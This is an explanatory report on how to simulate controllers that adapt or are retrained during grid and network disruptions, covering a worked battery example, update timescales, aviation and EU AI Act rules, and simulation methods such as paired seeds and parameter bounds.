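# Simulating Controllers That Keep Learning or Are Retrained During a Disruption

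## Controllers that learn in operation, and what a disruption does to them

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements and chooses actions to keep a system in a desired condition. Examples include thermostats, autopilots, the software that raises and lowers a power station's output, and the program in a mobile-phone mast that picks a transmission speed for each handset. Many controllers run on settings that an engineer fixed in advance. A learning controller's settings change while it is in use, either because it adjusts them from its own measurements or because its owner installs a newly trained version from time to time.

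Grid operators, network companies and aircraft makers simulate storms, equipment failures and cyberattacks to find out what these events would do to their systems. Each simulation needs a model of the controllers as well as of the wires or the airframe. The easiest model is a copy of the controller from before the event, but if the real controller would have changed during the event, the copy is out of date from then on. The simulation may then show a blackout that the real controller would have learned to prevent, or a recovery that the real controller's changes would have spoiled.

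### A battery, three power lines and a city

Suppose a city draws 1,800 megawatts over three identical power lines, 600 on each. A line can carry 800 megawatts indefinitely. Above that, the wire heats and sags, and after some minutes it touches a tree or its protective switch disconnects it. The city has a large battery, whose controller discharges K megawatts for every megawatt by which the flow per line exceeds 700. This rule is the controller's policy, which determines how it turns readings into actions. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that fix a policy. The only parameter here is K, a gain, which sets how strongly the controller responds. A neural network can have millions of parameters, called weights. The flow readings are the controller's telemetry, the measurements it receives, which may differ from the true condition of the lines.

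The battery normally sits idle. When lightning takes out one line, the other two would each have to carry 900 megawatts without the battery. The battery starts to discharge, and each megawatt it supplies reduces the flow on each surviving line by half a megawatt. The flow per line settles at 700 + 200/(1 + K/2) megawatts. With K at 3, the flow is 780 megawatts and both lines stay in service. With K at 1, it is 833 megawatts, and after some minutes one of the two lines drops out. The last line then carries far more than its limit and fails within seconds, and the city loses its supply. A sequence like this, in which each failure makes further failures more likely, is called a cascade.

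If K is 1, the city loses power under a frozen controller, one whose parameters do not change during the period studied. A learning controller that raises K to 3 in the first few minutes prevents this. The reverse can also happen. If K starts at 3 and the flow meter sticks at 900 the moment the line fails, a frozen controller discharges 600 megawatts, which is more than the situation needs, and the lines run cool until the battery is empty. A learning controller also has an update rule, a procedure that turns recent data into new parameters. Suppose its rule lowers K whenever discharging fails to bring the reading down, to avoid wearing out the battery for no benefit. Because the meter is stuck, the rule lowers K to 0.5. The battery then supplies only 100 megawatts, and the lines carry 850 each while the meter still shows 900.

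### Four ways in which behaviour changes

The simplest change a controller can make in operation is to adjust a few gains. The battery controller could compare each change in its own output with the change in flow that follows. If 100 megawatts of discharge lowers the flow per line by 33, three lines are in service; if it lowers the flow by 50, there are two, and the update rule can reset K to suit. Mobile-phone networks make similar adjustments continually. A base station keeps one correction for each handset, raising it slightly after every block of data that arrives intact and lowering it by a larger step after every block that fails. This holds the failure rate near a chosen target, often one in ten. Aircraft designers tried self-adjusting gains as early as the 1960s, on the X-15 rocket plane among others. Because each adjusted number has a physical meaning, an engineer can set upper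 and lower limits on it.

When the policy is a neural network that learns online, every update moves all or most of its weights a small step in the direction that would have reduced the latest errors. No single weight has a meaning that would let an engineer set limits on it. A correction for current conditions can also change what the network would do in other conditions, and nobody will find out until those conditions return.

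Engineers update most machine-learning systems in industry periodically. They collect data, train a new version away from the live system, test it and switch it on. The controller does not learn between switches, so its behaviour changes in jumps. A simulation of such a controller needs two dates for each version, the day its training data end and the day it takes over, which can be months apart.

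The last kind is easy to overlook because its parameters don't change. A recurrent neural network carries a set of numbers from each step to the next, so the same reading can produce different actions depending on what came before. A language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions by generating text, keeps a written log of the event so far and sometimes notes from earlier sessions. Both are frozen controllers by the definition above, yet either may act very differently at the end of a disruption than at the start. A snapshot, meaning a copy of the parameters at one moment, will not reproduce that behaviour unless someone also copies the memory.

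Real installations mix these approaches. A company may retrain a network every month and use a simple rule to adjust one gain on its output every second.

### Update intervals and the length of an event

Whether it matters that a controller changes during a disruption depends first on how long the disruption lasts and on the update interval, the time between parameter changes. Gain adjustment commonly runs every few milliseconds to every few seconds. Online learning of many weights can run at each control step or once an hour, and retraining can run anywhere from daily to less than once a year.

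The duration of disruptions varies even more. Protective relays disconnect a faulty high-voltage line in about a tenth of a second, and the resulting swings among the generators die out or get worse within about ten seconds. The blackout of 14 August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Ontario took just over an hour to develop, from the loss of the first major line in Ohio at 15:05 to the end of the cascade at about 16:13, and most of the failures came in the last seven minutes. France's first COVID-19 lockdown, which made forecasts of electricity demand inaccurate, lasted eight weeks.

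The number of updates during an event is the event's length divided by the update interval. The intervals in this table are illustrative.

| Kind of change | Assumed interval | Grid swing (10 seconds) | Cascade (1 hour) | Lockdown (8 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few gains | 0.1 second | 100 | 36,000 | 48 million |
| Online learning of many weights | 1 minute | 0 | 60 | 81,000 |
| Retraining and replacement | 1 month | 0 | 0 | about 2 |
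| Fixed weights with a memory | none | memory only | memory only | memory only |

If a disruption is much shorter than the interval between controller updates, a frozen controller is the right model, provided the simulation uses the version that was actually running. A scheduled replacement could still happen during the disruption. If the two are independent, the chance of this is the disruption's length divided by the interval, or about one in 700 for a one-hour cascade and a monthly replacement. If the disruption spans a handful of updates, the scenario should treat each one as a separate event and include its date. If it spans thousands, the controller and the system change together, and no single snapshot can represent the controller.

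The count of updates can mislead, because each update may change very little. If each one closes one per cent of the gap between the current parameters and the good ones, closing half the gap takes 69 updates. At one update a minute, that is longer than the whole of the 2003 cascade. If engineers retrain a forecasting model one week into a lockdown, using the past twelve months of hourly data, only 168 of the 8,760 hours, or two per cent, come from the new conditions, and the result will be very nearly the old model. If engineers then need three weeks to check a new version, nothing from the first week of the event can affect behaviour before the fourth. The useful number is therefore the number of updates that contain data from the event, give those data substantial weight and take effect before the event is over, which is smaller than the number in the table.

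### A hard time to learn, and a bad time to stand still

A disruption is hard to learn from because its conditions are, almost by definition, new. In ordinary operation the battery controller never reads a flow above 700 megawatts, so its data contain no information about how large K should be. Control engineers say such data lack excitation, meaning enough variation to identify the parameters being learned. What the controller can learn on ordinary days becomes outdated as soon as the disruption begins. For example, 100 megawatts of discharge no longer lowers the flow on each line by 33 megawatts once the first line fails.

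The controller also has little data to learn from. A control centre that polls its substations every four seconds receives about 105 readings from each instrument in seven minutes, and successive readings are so alike that they carry far less information than 105 independent ones would. Some readings are also misleading about cause. If an operator disconnects a suburb by hand while the battery is discharging, the flow drops, and an update rule that has no record of the operator's action will attribute the drop to the battery.

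Telemetry tends to fail along with the system it measures. Substations lose power, communication links fill up, and instruments operate outside their calibrated range. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, the alarm software in the Ohio utility's control room stopped working nearly an hour before the first major line failed. The regional coordinator's state estimator, which reconstructs the condition of the grid from telemetry, gave no reliable results for most of the afternoon, partly because it lacked the correct status of lines that were out of service. No learning controller was involved that day, but one that was running would have learned from the same telemetry.

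A frozen controller can also fail, because its parameters come from older data, and if they do not suit the event they will be wrong throughout. With K fixed at 1, the battery loses the city every time. A model that nobody updates during an eight-week lockdown repeats the same mistake every morning. People can retune a frozen controller by hand, but they need time and good information, which they lack in a fast cascade.

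Bad telemetry hurts both frozen and learning controllers. A frozen controller that reads a stuck meter acts wrongly until the meter recovers, then acts as designed again. A learning controller may update its parameters using the false reading, in which case the damage outlasts the fault. But the error a frozen controller makes even with good telemetry never shrinks. Which controller performs better depends on how wrong the fixed policy is, how quickly the update rule can correct it with the data it actually receives, and how much time passes before something irreversible happens, such as a line dropping out. These factors can't be determined by general argument, and the better controller can differ between two events on the same grid.

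### What operators use and what regulators allow in late 2026

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (Version I, 2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A manufacturer trains learned AI and shows that it is safe before anyone flies with it. The FAA classifies an algorithm by whether it remains under the designer's direct control or adapts in the field. The agency avoids the more common terms "offline" and "online" because readers might take "online" to mean connected to the internet.

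The FAA expects existing rules on aircraft systems to suffice for learned AI, although the methods for showing compliance will have to change. A manufacturer may record data in service, retrain on them and issue a new version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again. The FAA notes that this limits how often updates can come. In the ratio above, the update interval therefore cannot be shorter than the time assurance takes, which for certified aircraft is very likely far longer than any flight. The FAA's example of machine learning already in aviation is ACAS X, the newer standard for the system that warns pilots of an impending collision. It fits this pattern because engineers developed its risk models with machine learning on the ground.

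The FAA is much more cautious about learning AI. Since nobody can qualify every version of a system that keeps changing, the FAA wants assurance to cover the learning process itself, and it treats how to do this as a research topic. It warns that such a system may adapt in ways that degrade its performance, and that cases in which it learns "anomalous, ungeneralizable, or inaccurate information" will need new safeguards. New regulations may follow, perhaps requiring active monitoring or repeated certification. The FAA calls the roadmap a living document but does not appear to have published a later version. Under the roadmap's definitions, a fixed network with a memory seems to count as learned AI because its weights are static, even if its behaviour changes during a flight.

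Europe's 2024 position was worded more strictly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning to models that are "frozen" at the time of approval, and excluded online learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Aviation engineers grade components from level A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, down to level E, where it has no effect on safety. EASA also said it would at first accept no machine-learning component at levels A or B in airborne equipment, and only level D for models that learn from unlabelled data.

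In June 2026 the agency published a proposed Issue 03 for comment. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. Including reinforcement learning does not by itself mean that the proposal allows learning in flight, since an engineer can train a policy this way in a simulator and freeze it before the first flight.

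Binding rules are further off. EASA published its first proposal for AI regulations in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the comment period had been closed for six months and the agency had not yet answered the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular parts of aviation. The applications being considered are mostly modest. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, lists camera systems that spot other aircraft, help with visual landings or find debris on a runway, along with tools for maintenance, traffic flow and detecting conflicts between flight paths. Most of these perceive or advise, and few are controllers in the strict sense.

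Outside aviation, the main law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Its definition of an AI system, which appears in the AI Act Explorer's *AI Act Documents*, includes machines that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Article 15 contains the clause most relevant to learning controllers. It requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs to later operations, and to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The drafters probably had in mind something like a policing tool that sends patrols where it has already sent them. The wording is oddly broad when applied to a controller, because a controller's outputs always influence its later inputs by design. When it discharges a battery, for example, the flow reading changes. The clause's effect on controllers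 will therefore depend largely on what counts as a biased output when the output is a number of megawatts.

Recital 155 of the AI Act, in the text on the AI Act Explorer website, presents monitoring after release as key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn. Under Article 43, as adopted in 2024, changes to such a system that its provider has described in advance do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not trigger a new conformity assessment. This gives a learning controller in a power grid a legal route that aviation does not yet offer, as long as its maker can say beforehand how learning may change it. That is a reasonable demand for a single gain with a floor and a ceiling, but a hard one for a large network that learns online.

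These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses, which include critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cooley's list of the main amendments includes no change to the feedback-loop clause. The amendments do narrow the term "safety component". A function that only assists users or optimises performance no longer falls automatically under the high-risk rules if its failure would endanger nobody. A battery controller that buys and sells power for profit might therefore fall outside those rules, but the one that keeps the city's lines below their limits should not.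 Systems already on the market before the deadline may continue under the old terms as long as their design does not change materially, but it is unclear whether retraining a controller every month counts as such a change.

Electricity companies mostly use AI to inform decisions rather than to control equipment directly. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reported in October that American utilities use it to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, and that uneven results and poor auditability hold back wider use. Operators schedule power stations using these forecasts, so retraining a forecasting model during a disruption changes what the grid does a day later. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to trace afterwards which data an AI system had taken in, how it had acted on them and why. This is one person's opinion,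 and no survey backs it. A faithful replay of a past event needs the parameters in force at each moment, the telemetry as it arrived and the contents of any memory. If the expert is right, most utilities would lack these records and could not simulate the event faithfully, whatever method they used.

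## Ways to represent a changing controller in a simulation

A frozen controller needs only one equation in a simulation, which gives its action as a function of the latest readings. A learning controller needs a second, because its parameters move as well. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, write the usual pair like this:

```
u     = C1(θ, φ, t)
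dθ/dt = C2(θ, φ, t)
```

The action is u, the parameters are θ (theta), and φ (phi) is all the data the controller has at time t. C1 is the policy and C2 is the update rule. The second line gives the rate at which the parameters change. For a controller that updates in steps, it instead gives the next value of θ from the current one.

For the city battery, C1 is the discharge rule and θ is K. C2 can be the MIT rule, which Whitaker and colleagues proposed in 1958: dθ/dt = −k × e × (de/dθ). The error e is the measured value minus the desired value, de/dθ is how strongly the error responds to the parameter, and k sets how fast the parameter changes. Suppose the desired flow is 780 megawatts per line. After the lightning strike, a K of 1 gives a flow of 833, so the error is 53 and the rule raises K. With k at 0.0002 and time in minutes, K takes about five minutes to reach 2, where the flow falls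 to the 800-megawatt limit. With k ten times smaller, it takes about fifty minutes, and one of the lines has probably failed by then. Both cases have the same policy C1 and the same starting value of K, so a simulation without C2 would give the same result for both.

### A changing policy as a fixed rule

In a record of only readings and actions, a changing controller will respond to the same reading with different actions on different days. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) gives the example of a website that may recommend different articles to the same reader as its algorithm collects data. The paper handles this by adding the whole history of readings, actions and results to the policy's inputs. The function that gives the probability of each action then stays fixed while the history changes.

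A controller's history grows with every step, so real controllers keep a summary of it. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls this summary the "agent state". Past events affect the controller's actions only through the agent state, and a fixed function computes the next agent state from the current one and the newest data. The paper divides the agent state into the controller's picture of its current situation, its knowledge about the system, and working data such as cached calculations. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) adds a random number to the function's inputs, which matters because many learning controllers try actions at random to learn their effects.

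Let x be the physical condition of the grid and z the controller's summary. A single function G takes x, z and the random numbers for one time step and returns x and z for the next. G is the same on every step, however much the controller learns, because its learning is represented by changes in z.

This works only if z holds everything that can affect later behaviour: the parameters, any memory, the stored data that the update rule will use, the controller's position in its sequence of random numbers, and the optimiser state. The optimiser is the part of the update rule that sets the size and direction of each step. Adam, a very common optimiser for neural networks, keeps two running averages for every weight, so copying a network with a million weights means copying three million numbers, plus the stored data. If the simulation restarts with the weights but without the averages, Adam's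 first step moves nearly every weight by the full normal amount, whether the error is large or tiny.

A simulation that copies only a controller's current policy can miss differences in how it will learn, because two controllers can act identically now and still respond differently to the same reward. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) studies a controller that estimates the value of each action, called a Q-value, and favours the action with the higher estimate. When there are two actions, the odds between them depend only on the difference between their Q-values, so a controller with Q-values of 1 and 0 has the same policy as one with 11 and 10. Suppose each takes its first action, receives a reward of 3, and moves that action's estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward, ignoring future rewards. The first controller's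 estimate rises from 1 to 1.2, which strengthens its preference for that action. The second's falls from 11 to 10.2, which leaves a gap of only 0.2 between its two estimates and a much weaker preference.

Enlarging the state can make a linear system nonlinear. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, shows this with a simple system in which a quantity x changes at a rate a × x. If a is constant, doubling the starting value of x doubles every later value. This proportionality is lost if a also changes, because the rate is then a product of two changing quantities. The battery's discharge is also a product, of K and the excess flow, so an engineer who has simulated the loss of a small line cannot scale up the result to estimate the loss of a large one and has to simulate both.

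### The loop, and what the learner may read

In outline, a simulation that carries the whole state looks like this:

```
start with grid condition x and controller state z
    (z = θ, memory, stored data, optimiser state, random state)

for each time step:
    y = telemetry(x)               # noisy, late, missing or stuck
    u = policy(θ, memory, y)
    store y and u
    x = grid_step(x, u, event)     # the true physics
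    if learning is on and an update is due:
        θ, optimiser state = update_rule(θ, stored data, optimiser state)
    record x, y, u and θ
```

Only the physics and the instrument model use the true condition x. Everything the controller uses to act or learn has to pass through the telemetry line. If the update rule uses x directly, the simulated controller learns as if its instruments were perfect, even while the event is destroying them.

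This requirement is easiest to break when computing the reward, the score from which many update rules learn, because a programmer can calculate it from the simulator's own variables in one line. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, reports a small information leak of a similar kind. The model includes a regulator that learns how hard to enforce a rule and is supposed to work from old information, but its update used the current alarm level to estimate what would happen next. Itkin discloses the inconsistency and presents that experiment as exploratory.

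Limited telemetry can also hide a disruption. Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025), in *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, model a mobile-phone network whose controller receives only coarse observations. They argue that conditions before and after a disaster produce some of the same observations. The controller then gets familiar readings in an unfamiliar pattern, and no single reading identifies the disaster. A simulated learner given the true state would have a far easier task.

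The simulated clock stops while the update rule runs, but a real grid keeps changing during the computation. If an update takes forty seconds to compute, the simulation should keep using the old parameters for forty simulated seconds before switching to the new ones.

Mosaik is an open-source program that synchronises separate simulators and passes data between them. *ANALYSE* (2023) describes a companion tool that presents a set of coupled grid models to a learning program as one environment with observations, actions and rewards. *Coupling OMNeT++ and mosaik for integrated Co-Simulation of ICT-reliant Smart Grids* (2022) connects mosaik to a simulator of communication networks, so telemetry can arrive late because the modelled network is congested. This is more realistic than a fixed delay chosen by the analyst.

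### Six representations

Running the update rule inside the model is one of six ways to represent the controller, and the most demanding.

| Representation | What it needs | Cost of running | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One snapshot | Parameters and memory at the start of the event | Lowest | Every parameter change during the event |
| Timetable of snapshots | Each version and the time it takes over | Low | Changes that depend on how the event unfolds |
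| Learner in the loop | The update rule, the full controller state and a model of the telemetry | Highest | Whatever the simulator has wrong |
| Averaged equation | A formula for the average update | Low | Chance, and learning from few data |
| Bound on parameter movement | A cap on each update and the update interval | A short calculation and a few runs | The direction of the change |
| Random drift fitted to logs | Records of past parameters or behaviour | Many cheap runs | Changes that the event itself causes |

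Simulations usually represent a controller with one snapshot of its learned behaviour. According to *ADAGE* (2025), most simulations that give people or firms learned behaviour fix that behaviour once training ends, and someone has to retrain it when conditions change. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that "online" training almost always happens inside a simulator, after which the policy runs frozen. The exception it gives is a hotel pricing system that revised its estimates from actual revenue during live operation. A single snapshot therefore suits most of the systems in the survey, but not the hotel's.

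A timetable of controller snapshots works when owners replace the controller on a fixed schedule. *Learning to recover* (2026) describes a planning system for log trucks in which a separate policy is trained for each week's plan before the week begins, so that it is ready when breakdowns and delays occur. To simulate a year of that operation, an analyst needs 52 snapshots and the times of the switches. A timetable would be wrong if a midweek disruption could trigger early retraining, because the switch time would then depend on simulated events.

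Several published models run a learning algorithm inside the simulation. In the demonstrator of *Adversarial Resilience Learning* (2018), programs take turns acting on a simulated power grid, and a learning algorithm changes each program's weights after every step. Itkin's social model has 240 agents on a network, each choosing between loyal, moderate and radical behaviour, and an institution that punishes them based on an alarm signal several steps old. The learning agents keep a table of Q-values for 36 possible situations and update an entry on each of the 500 steps.

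A paper with "in the loop" in its title may not simulate learning during the event. In *Policy Gradient-Based EMT-in-the-Loop Learning to Mitigate Sub-Synchronous Control Interactions*, Mukherjee, Hossain and colleagues (2025) connect a learning program to a detailed simulator of electrical waveforms, but they update the network's weights only during training. For the test, they switch on the trained network in the middle of an oscillation. It retunes a wind farm's gains while its own weights stay fixed, so in this report's terms the test uses a snapshot.

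An averaged equation replaces thousands of small random updates with their mean. For example, a mobile-phone base station keeps a correction for each handset, which might rise by 0.01 decibels after an intact block and fall by 0.09 after a failed one. If a fraction p of the blocks fail, the average change per block is 0.01 × (1 − p) − 0.09 × p, or 0.01 − 0.1p. This is zero at the target failure rate of one block in ten. If interference raises the failure rate to three in ten, the correction falls by an average of 0.02 decibels per block, or two decibels a second at 100 blocks a second. The simulation no longer has to model every block, and the result is accurate because each step is tiny and there are many blocks.

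The method is less reliable for more complicated learners. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018) derives its equations by assuming that the learner gathers an unlimited batch of experience before each update. Goll and colleagues found that an older, widely used equation for Q-learning does not describe the algorithm. Its derivation assumes that every Q-value changes on every step, whereas the real algorithm updates only the value of the action it has just taken. In their test case, two programs repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or to exploit each other. Under some settings the real algorithm cooperates for so long that the behaviour looks permanent, then stops, and the older equation cannot reproduce this.

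A version that learns from batches matches its equation when each batch holds roughly 1,000 to 10,000 interactions, but matches it poorly when batches are smaller. In the last minutes of a cascade like that of 2003, a control centre would get about 105 readings from each instrument, which is far too few. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that such equations leave out the reuse of stored data and the neural network itself, and that with a finite number of learners, chance can push a system out of a state that the equations classify as stable.

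Itkin's paper contains both an equation and a simulation, so the two can be compared directly. In the equation, the share of radical agents, x, changes at the rate x(1 − x)[a − C × p], where a is the advantage of acting radically, C is the penalty and p is the chance of punishment, which depends on the value of x some time earlier. The share settles if this delay is below a critical value and oscillates forever if it is above. The simulation with learning agents had no such sharp threshold. The proportion of "runaway" runs, in which the radical share passed 40 per cent, rose gradually from 10 per cent with no delay to 36 per cent at a delay of eight steps and 72 per cent at thirty. Agents that followed a simple fixed reaction to the alarm did show a sharp change, between delays of two and three steps. The equation therefore predicted the direction of the delay's effect fairly well, but not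 how gradually it would appear among learning agents.

If only the vendor has the update rule, analysts can fall back on random drift fitted to logs, which treats each parameter change as a random step whose typical size comes from past records. (This is different from the parameter drift that can precede a burst.) If the logs show that an update typically moves K by 0.006 in either direction, then after 24 updates K will typically have moved by 0.006 × √24, or about 0.03. The method's weakness is that it assumes the steps are independent. In a disruption the same error persists, so every update may push K the same way, and 24 updates would then move it by about 0.14, five times as far.

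Some methods recover more about how behaviour changes than a random-walk model does. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) estimates from records of liver transplant decisions how the decision-makers' knowledge developed over time. *Inverse Online Learning* (2022) fits a policy that reacts to its own past results, using only the logged situations, choices and outcomes. Both reconstruct how behaviour changed under recorded conditions, which do not include an unprecedented blackout.

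### How far the parameters can move

An analyst sometimes needs only a bound on how far the controller can change, and can find it without simulating any learning. Many update rules limit the size of each step. If the battery's rule can change K by at most 0.01 per update and updates every 5 minutes, it makes at most 24 updates in a 2-hour event, so K can end no more than 0.24 from where it started, whatever the data.

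Whether 0.24 is small depends on where K starts. The lines are safe if K is at least 2.

- If K starts at 3, it stays between 2.76 and 3.24, and the flow per line stays between 776 and 784 megawatts. The lines survive under every possible course of learning.
- If K starts at 1, it cannot rise above 1.24. The flow is at least 823, and the city loses its supply whatever the controller learns.
- If K starts at 2.1, the flow could be anything from 792 to 804. Only here does the analyst need the update rule.

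If a 30-second event starts just after an update, no other update occurs during it, so a snapshot is exact as long as it includes any memory the controller has. If the event could start at any moment, there is a one in ten chance that an update occurs during it, and that update can change K by at most 0.01.

The same cap is useless for a faster learner. With an update every 10 seconds, the 2-hour event allows 720 updates and a total change of up to 7.2. K could then fall from 3 to zero or rise to 10.2, which covers every outcome from a blackout to a needlessly drained battery. The real controller's K would almost certainly change much less, but the bound does not account for this.

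The bound is loose for large networks even when there are few updates. If an output depends on 1,000 weights that each multiply an input of up to 1 and can each move by 0.24, the output can move by as much as 240. One tighter method, from *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), follows the training procedure step by step and computes an interval that contains every value each parameter could reach if an attacker altered the data within set limits. The method is meant to defend against sabotage, but an analyst could in principle apply it to faulty telemetry.

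In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) start from the behaviour they want to keep and compute a box around the current parameters inside which every network keeps it. The controller can then learn by any method, as long as the program moves any parameter that leaves the box back to its edge after each update. In small grid worlds where a controller must cross a frozen lake without falling through the holes, this preserved the safe behaviour, while a common alternative that only penalises large changes did not.

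The guarantee holds only if engineers can list the situations in which some action is dangerous and mark the dangerous actions, and if the controller always takes its top-ranked action. It also covers only the original task, so it does not apply to a disruption that changes which actions are dangerous. The bounding method becomes looser as networks get deeper, which shrinks the box. In a simulation, engineers can use the box to prove that learning during the event will not spoil how the controller handles ordinary conditions afterwards, but not to establish how it will handle the event itself.

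### Paired runs, and a run that freezes at the start

Analysts can use paired runs to measure how much learning contributes to an outcome, which a single run with learning on cannot show. They simulate the event with adaptation on and again with it off, using the same random draws, and subtract one result from the other. The weather, faults and demand are the same in both runs, so the difference comes from adaptation.

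Pairing means running both versions of a simulation with the same seed, the number that fixes a program's sequence of random draws. According to *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025), pairing with n seeds lowers the variance of the estimated difference by 2/n times the covariance of the two outcomes, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. If the correlation is 0.9 and both outcomes vary equally, one paired run is as informative as ten unpaired ones. Sharma tested this on an economic simulator in which a government learns its tax policy, with and without a universal basic income. From 44 runs, the estimated effect on a standard index of wealth inequality was −0.039, with a 95 per cent interval of −0.052 to −0.027 when paired. Treating the same runs as unpaired gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero and so would not have shown whether inequality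 fell.

Two runs that start from the same seed can still face different random events. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, explain that most disease models take all their random numbers from one sequence, so once one run uses a number that its twin does not, every later number can end up serving a different purpose. Learning controllers are especially prone to this because one that tries random actions uses numbers that its frozen twin does not, and the next lightning strike then hits different lines in the two simulations. Klein and colleagues give each kind of decision its own sequence and move all the sequences to a known position at every time step. In some of their applications, this cut the number of simulations needed by more than a factor of ten.

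Comparing a run with adaptation on to a run with it off is still ambiguous, because adaptation can be switched off either at installation or just before the disruption. Suppose the installer set the battery's K to 0.8, and the controller raised it to 2.2 after an earlier incident. Lightning then takes out a line, and the flow meter sticks at 900. If adaptation has been off since installation, K is 0.8, the lines carry 820 megawatts each, and the city loses power. If adaptation is on throughout, K starts at 2.2, but the controller lowers it to 0.5 in response to the stuck meter, the lines carry 850 megawatts each, and the city again loses power. An analyst might conclude from these two runs that adaptation does not matter.

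If the controller learns normally until the event and then stops updating, K stays at 2.2, the battery discharges 440 megawatts, the lines carry 680 megawatts each, and the city keeps its supply for as long as the battery lasts. The controller's earlier learning would have kept the city supplied, but its updates during the event undid that. The extra run takes little computation because the analyst can copy the full state (x, z) when the event begins and continue from the copy with updates switched off.

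Itkin's results show why the choice of comparison controller matters. With a delay of 20 steps, runaway occurred in 66 per cent of runs with learning agents, 96 per cent with agents that reacted to the alarm by a simple threshold, and none with "fixed-policy" agents, which chose at random from unchanging probabilities and ignored the alarm. A frozen controller still reads its telemetry and responds to it, so the threshold agents are the closer equivalent, and the learning agents did better than they did. Without any delay, the learning agents did worse than the threshold agents, with runaway in 10 per cent of runs against none. Itkin also found that the agents' learning had settled by about step 200 of 500, and judged each run by its second half. The experiment therefore measured mostly what the agents had already learned. An extra group with Q-tables frozen at step 250 would have shown whether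 continued learning still mattered.

Pairing helps less when an event is near a tipping point. If a one-megawatt difference decides whether a line trips, two runs with identical draws can have very different outcomes, and the correlation that made pairing efficient disappears. Sharma notes that pairing is worse than independent runs if the correlation turns negative. An analyst can estimate the correlation from the first twenty or so pairs before deciding how many more to run.

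### When the simulated learner learns the wrong thing

A learning controller in a simulation adapts to the simulated grid, including its errors. Suppose the simulator assumes that each megawatt from the battery lowers the flow on a line by 0.5, and the true figure is 0.4 because some of the power takes another path. With the MIT rule and a target of 780, the simulated K settles at 3 and the battery discharges 240 megawatts. The real K would settle at 3.75 and the battery would discharge 300. Both flows come out at 780, so comparing simulated and measured flow would not reveal the error, which now affects K, a parameter that few people check. But a 600 megawatt-hour battery would last two and a half hours in the simulation and only two in reality. With a frozen K, the simulated and measured flows would have differed, and someone might have noticed the error.

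Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues (2021) observe in *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* that such modelling errors also often cause policies trained offline in simulation to perform badly in real-time control. They keep the trained policy in an outer loop and add a fast adaptive controller in an inner loop to correct for the mismatch during operation. They tested the design on a simulated quadrotor landing on a moving platform, so the evidence that it closes the gap between simulation and reality also comes from a simulation.

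Shortcuts that save computing time add further errors. Waveform-level grid simulation is so slow that Mukherjee and colleagues used one representative run for all gains within a preset range, so the learner could not detect differences between them. The practical defence is to repeat the event with several versions of the physics, changing the line properties, delays and demand within plausible limits, and to distrust any benefit of learning that appears in only one version. Where logs exist, a stronger test is to compare the simulated changes in the controller's parameters with those recorded during a past event.

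The update rule is often unavailable because the vendor may regard it as a trade secret. The vendor may still supply a compiled program that the simulation can call, which gives a true learner in the loop as long as the program accepts simulated telemetry and can save and reload its full state. Failing that, the buyer can ask for the cap on each update and the update interval, which are enough to calculate the bound. If the vendor won't provide those either, the remaining option is fitted drift, which depends on logs that many operators may not have kept.

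Even with the right rule and good physics, one run is weak evidence. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports that the same method, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with four different seeds, produced robot-arm controllers that succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 out of 10 attempts. With 50 demonstrations the scores were 3, 9, 3 and 6, and no seed was consistently the best. Part of this spread is test noise, since the same trained controller does not get the same score every time, but for this method the differences between seeds were larger than that noise could explain.

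Five to twenty seeds are now standard in research on learned control, according to *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026). *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of test problems for learning controllers in power systems, uses five seeds with 10 to 50 test episodes each and compares controllers on episodes matched by seed. Episodes with the same seed share one trained controller, so 250 episodes from five seeds give less information than 250 independent trainings would.

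These numbers may be enough to compare average performance, but they are small for estimating the risk of rare disasters. Itkin used 50 seeds per condition, and the drop in runaway from 32 to 20 per cent when the regulator could learn could still have been due to chance. If 50 simulated events produce no blackout, the true probability could still be nearly 6 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. A modest study with three kinds of run, 20 seeds and five versions of the physics needs 300 simulations of a single event.

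## What stability theory shows about a single adapting controller

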